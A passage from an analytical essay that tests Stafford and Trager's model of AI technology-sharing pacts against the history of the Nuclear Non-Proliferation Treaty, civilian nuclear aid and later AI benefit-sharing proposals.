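The treaty began as a US-Soviet project to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology to any state that did not already have it. Many states without the bomb objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Some of them were hard to ignore, because a 1958 US intelligence estimate had judged them capable of developing nuclear weapons within ten years.

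The United States and the Soviet Union started revising their draft in the second half of 1967. Under Article III of the final treaty, inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Under Article IV, all parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers also promised to give up their own arsenals eventually, but set no date. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

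Stafford and Trager compare civilian nuclear technology to basic AI knowledge and the bomb to TAI. Civilian knowledge is valuable in itself but also helps a state build a bomb. Reactor accidents and stolen nuclear material can harm other countries, as failures do in the model. Since much of the technology is not public, one state can be ahead of another. Stafford and Trager also see the Goldilocks effect in this history. They think the superpowers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close.

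The states that stayed out fit this only partly. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967, according to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), so it was probably too far along to accept. But Pakistan did not have a weapon until 1990, and then only with Chinese uranium and a Chinese bomb design. Japan and West Germany were technically far stronger than Pakistan, yet both joined. US nuclear weapons also protected them both. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some states received security guarantees as part of the deal for signing, but their model does not include these guarantees.

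A bigger difference is that the bomb already existed. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader reaches TAI immediately, and they say the strategic problem is much the same. That is hard to reconcile with the model, where the leader stops sharing as soon as it reaches TAI because the laggard can no longer hurt it. The United States still had a good reason to offer civilian technology in 1968, since each additional nuclear power would make the world more dangerous for the existing ones. The model leaves out this reason because the game ends when the first state reaches TAI. The treaty is therefore evidence that states will trade technology for restraint to stop a weapon from spreading, but much weaker evidence about a race to get the weapon first.

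The treaty also involves many states, while the model has only two. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty codifies a bargain between two groups. But the states in each group did not always act together. The Soviet Union helped China develop nuclear weapons, France helped Israel, and China helped Pakistan. A laggard with several possible suppliers has less to fear if one of them cuts it off.

### Did civilian aid slow the spread of the bomb?

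Some scholars deny that the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded aid for renouncing nuclear weapons. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced them when it signed the treaty, and was willing to help some states that stayed outside it. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of aid was essential to getting other states to accept the treaty. They point out that Swango also describes non-aligned states and US allies demanding something in return for joining.

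Both accounts could be right, since Swango writes about what Washington intended and Stafford and Trager about what other governments wanted. But whether outsiders could get the same help matters a great deal for the model. The pact enforces itself only because a laggard that breaks it loses the leader's technology. A state that could buy American reactors without signing the treaty gave up little by refusing.

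This changed after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require membership of nonproliferation agreements in return for aid. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that such offers worked. Gibbons counts Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among the states that joined the treaty partly to get Western nuclear technology. The model's conditional exchange seems to describe the years after 1974 better than the negotiations of the 1960s. However, it is harder to show that a state would have built a bomb if it had not joined than to show why it joined.

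The main evidence against the bargain comes from statistical studies. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for technical assistance from the IAEA itself.

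Kroenig looked at a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which includes bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received this kind of help. Israel's case shows how much it can matter. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests, and by 1967 Israel had a bomb.

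Kroenig's cases are a poor test of the treaty's bargain because the suppliers were often happy for the recipient to become stronger. The Soviet Union helped China between 1958 and 1960 partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Fuhrmann's study is a more serious challenge because it covers the kind of help that Article IV promises. Some of the correlation may come from governments that sought civilian aid because they were already considering a bomb. But we would also expect a correlation if reactors and trained physicists made a weapons programme easier.

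As Stafford and Trager note, Fuhrmann also finds in the same study that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. A defence of the bargain therefore has to weigh this effect of membership against that of aid, which seems to increase a state's ability to build weapons, and the net effect is much harder to estimate. Even single cases can be read both ways. Stafford and Trager think the prospect of civilian aid helped persuade Egypt not to pursue the bomb, whereas Kroenig stresses that Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive nuclear help in the 1960s and both refused.

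The model barely covers the case of a state that accepts aid in good faith and changes its mind later. The gap and the payoffs never change under the pact, so a laggard that would keep the pact in the first period would keep it in every later one. Real governments acquire new enemies, and Fuhrmann's finding about security threats suggests that past aid becomes most dangerous when they do. Pakistan, which bordered a nuclear-capable India after 1974, is one of the study's two main examples.

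### The proposal for AI

Stafford and Trager suggest that an intergovernmental organisation could do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It would share knowledge with states that promise to forgo certain kinds of research, development or use. Sanctions would help to stop dangerous technology from spreading. They would also make the shared knowledge harder to get elsewhere, which would keep it valuable as a reward. Stafford and Trager do not expect such an organisation to impose much on major powers, but it could make agreements between them easier to reach.

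Stafford and Trager warn that their analysis does not lead to firm policy conclusions. Some states can accept more risk of being cheated than others, depending on their position. A small country under a great power's nuclear umbrella can give up a technology more safely than the great power can. The model also includes only the interests of the two states in the race. If a technology is dangerous enough, everyone else might be better off with a complete ban. If it is very beneficial, a pact that slows it down could do the rest of the world more harm than good.

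In the model, simply not imposing export controls can count as sharing technology. American policy was already moving away from such sharing in 2022, the year the paper appeared, when the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced semiconductors to China.

#### What could a leader safely share?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to run reactors but bars most of them from building bombs. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't separate technology by kind, only into older and newer discoveries in the same line of research. Each unit of knowledge the laggard receives therefore brings it closer to TAI, and it stays behind only because the leader keeps advancing.

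The proposed institution would work more like the treaty, with some research forbidden and help available for the rest. Somebody would have to decide which AI research leads to TAI, which is difficult for a general-purpose technology. A better training method may be useful in medicine, weapons and AI research itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews one study that concludes from the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles that governments need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones before they can verify limits. If no such distinction exists for AI, the leader can instead share knowledge according to its age, but then it has to accept a rival that grows steadily more capable.

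#### Can the leader withhold anything?

A leader can bargain with knowledge only if the laggard cannot get it another way. Stafford and Trager recognise that AI discoveries spread quickly across borders, but point out that governments can restrict exports and academic collaboration. These restrictions do little once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy them. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. The laggard could also spy on the leader. In a study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz also reviews, Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

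The effect of leaks on the pact can be worked out from the model's payoffs. Suppose that every old discovery would reach the laggard anyway after eight periods. With Stafford and Trager's discount factor of 0.95, getting a discovery immediately is then worth only about a third as much to the laggard as it would be if the discovery never leaked. The leader also loses only about a third as much by sharing, so it is more willing to share. But a laggard that breaks the pact still receives the leaks, so it has less to lose by breaking it.

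Rival suppliers cause the same difficulty. Gibbons observed that Egypt was buying its nuclear technology from Russia and China and had not accepted the IAEA's strictest inspection agreement. Similarly, a country that can run a good open model from one AI power has little reason to accept another's conditions.

#### Who would measure the gap?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so there was no need to measure how far ahead anyone was. The technology-sharing pact, however, depends on the size of the lead. In Stafford and Trager's main example, it works when the laggard is two units behind but fails at one or three, so even a small disagreement about the gap could prevent a deal.

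Both sides would also have reasons to mislead each other about the gap between them. A leader would like its rival to think the race is hopeless, and a laggard would like the leader to think it is about to be overtaken. Public test scores would not be enough to measure the gap, because they cover only the models that developers choose to release or submit. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research up to a certain date, which avoids having to count units of research. But the two states would still not know whether the gap is one at which both would honor the agreement.

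#### No limit on the leader

The pact does not slow the leader down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a promise of eventual disarmament, but Stafford and Trager's model does not include restrictions on how a state uses TAI. The laggard has to accept that its rival will develop TAI first and decide alone what to do with it.

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected a similar proposal, the American Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises it, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study also argues that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Stafford and Trager's model represents the loss from coming second as a number, κ, and assumes that a laggard accepts a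 pact whenever doing so raises its expected payoff. If a government regards coming second as intolerable, κ is very large and the gap must be wider before the laggard will agree.

The laggard also needs to remain able to race, since only the threat of a race keeps the leader sharing. In the model, the laggard can resume research at full speed after any number of idle periods. In practice, its best researchers might have emigrated or changed fields. A state that has relied on its rival's discoveries for ten years may have little ability left to race, and the leader could then stop sharing.

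### When catching up makes a race safer

The pact keeps the gap constant, but a real transfer of technology might narrow it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, examines whether that would be dangerous. It models two states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and in every period it can wait or deploy any version up to that level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without risk.

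Each state gets −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. A state that deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge risks a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying a version one level lower reduces this to δ₁. In one of the examples that Stafford and colleagues plot, these probabilities are 11% and 1%.

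They compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. For a range of parameter values, the result depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the level-1 technology, meaning the chance that deploying it settles the contest one way or the other:

- If the product is at most 2δ₁, both states wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk in either race.
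- If it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys once it catches up. A close race is more dangerous.
- If it is higher still, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance at a risk of δ₁ instead of δ₀, so a close race is safer.

The first cutoff follows from the payoffs. If two evenly matched states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected loss of e/2. Deploying the weaker version removes the risk of losing with a probability equal to the technology's effectiveness, but carries a δ₁ chance of disaster. If δ₁ is 1% and losing is half as bad as a disaster, deploying is worthwhile even when the technology has only a 5% chance of settling the contest.

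Bitter rivals are thus safest when they are evenly matched or when the laggard is too weak to compete. The worst case is a laggard that is capable but frustrated. A technology-sharing pact could produce one, because the laggard becomes more capable each time the leader shares but never catches up. This may do no harm while the pact lasts, especially if the shared technology is well tested. But if relations deteriorate and the pact collapses, the leader faces a stronger rival with a reason to cut corners on safety.

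Sharing only safety research can also backfire. In an example with e = 0.3, the states avoid using their most powerful versions if the chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, they use those versions only when the states are level, and below 17% they always use them. Safety research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back such results until they can reduce the risk substantially. Backfiring is less of a concern when enmity is high, because the states may already be using the dangerous versions.

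### Passing technology to a rival

A transfer can be hard to carry out even if both governments want it. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. According to Hatz's summary, sharing information may be enough for simple technologies, but complex ones require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which exposes sensitive information and so takes a high degree of trust. Each state keeps Stafford and Trager's pact out of self-interest, so the pact does not depend on trust in the other side's promises. But the leader would still have to let its rival's scientists see how its systems work.

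RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being secure, and it may likewise want Chinese AI to be safe. But technical help with safety could also advance China's capabilities, so RAND suggests it may be better to stick to subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. The AI incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 is much closer to this advice than to Stafford and Trager's pact, under which the leader deliberately improves its rival's capabilities.

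Relations are difficult even in the older field of nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint centre for it near Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

### Later proposals

Most later proposals offer AI's benefits to partners but not to the main rival. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to states outside the group. Unlike the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model, members would accept regulation of their own development, as would the leader. But a rival that refused to join would get nothing, which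 would give it a strong reason to build its own supply.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider a wider range of benefits: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They think credible promises to share these benefits could make losing a race less harmful and so discourage states from entering it. They also warn that sharing technology could narrow the gap and tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, and that a country that comes to rely on foreign AI is vulnerable if the supplier breaks its promise.

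Dennis and colleagues consider sharing with a competitor mainly in a scenario where the United States has become extremely dominant. The United States might then offer China limited benefits as reassurance that China's basic economic and security interests were safe. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that far ahead shares only if it wants to avoid the harm from its rival's failures. Dennis and colleagues add the motive of keeping a desperate rival from destabilising the world.

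Trager returned to the nuclear model in 2024 with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Richard Jordan. Their "NPT+" proposal would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, subject to norms on its use, and would share the benefits with others. Hatz says it might depend less on intrusive monitoring than other designs.

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including *Safety Not Guaranteed* but not *The IAEA Solution*. These works often suggest an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the research, and governments do not agree on the dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The most practical lesson for technology sharing may be that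 most major suppliers made restraint a condition of civilian nuclear aid only after India had used such aid to build the device it tested in 1974.
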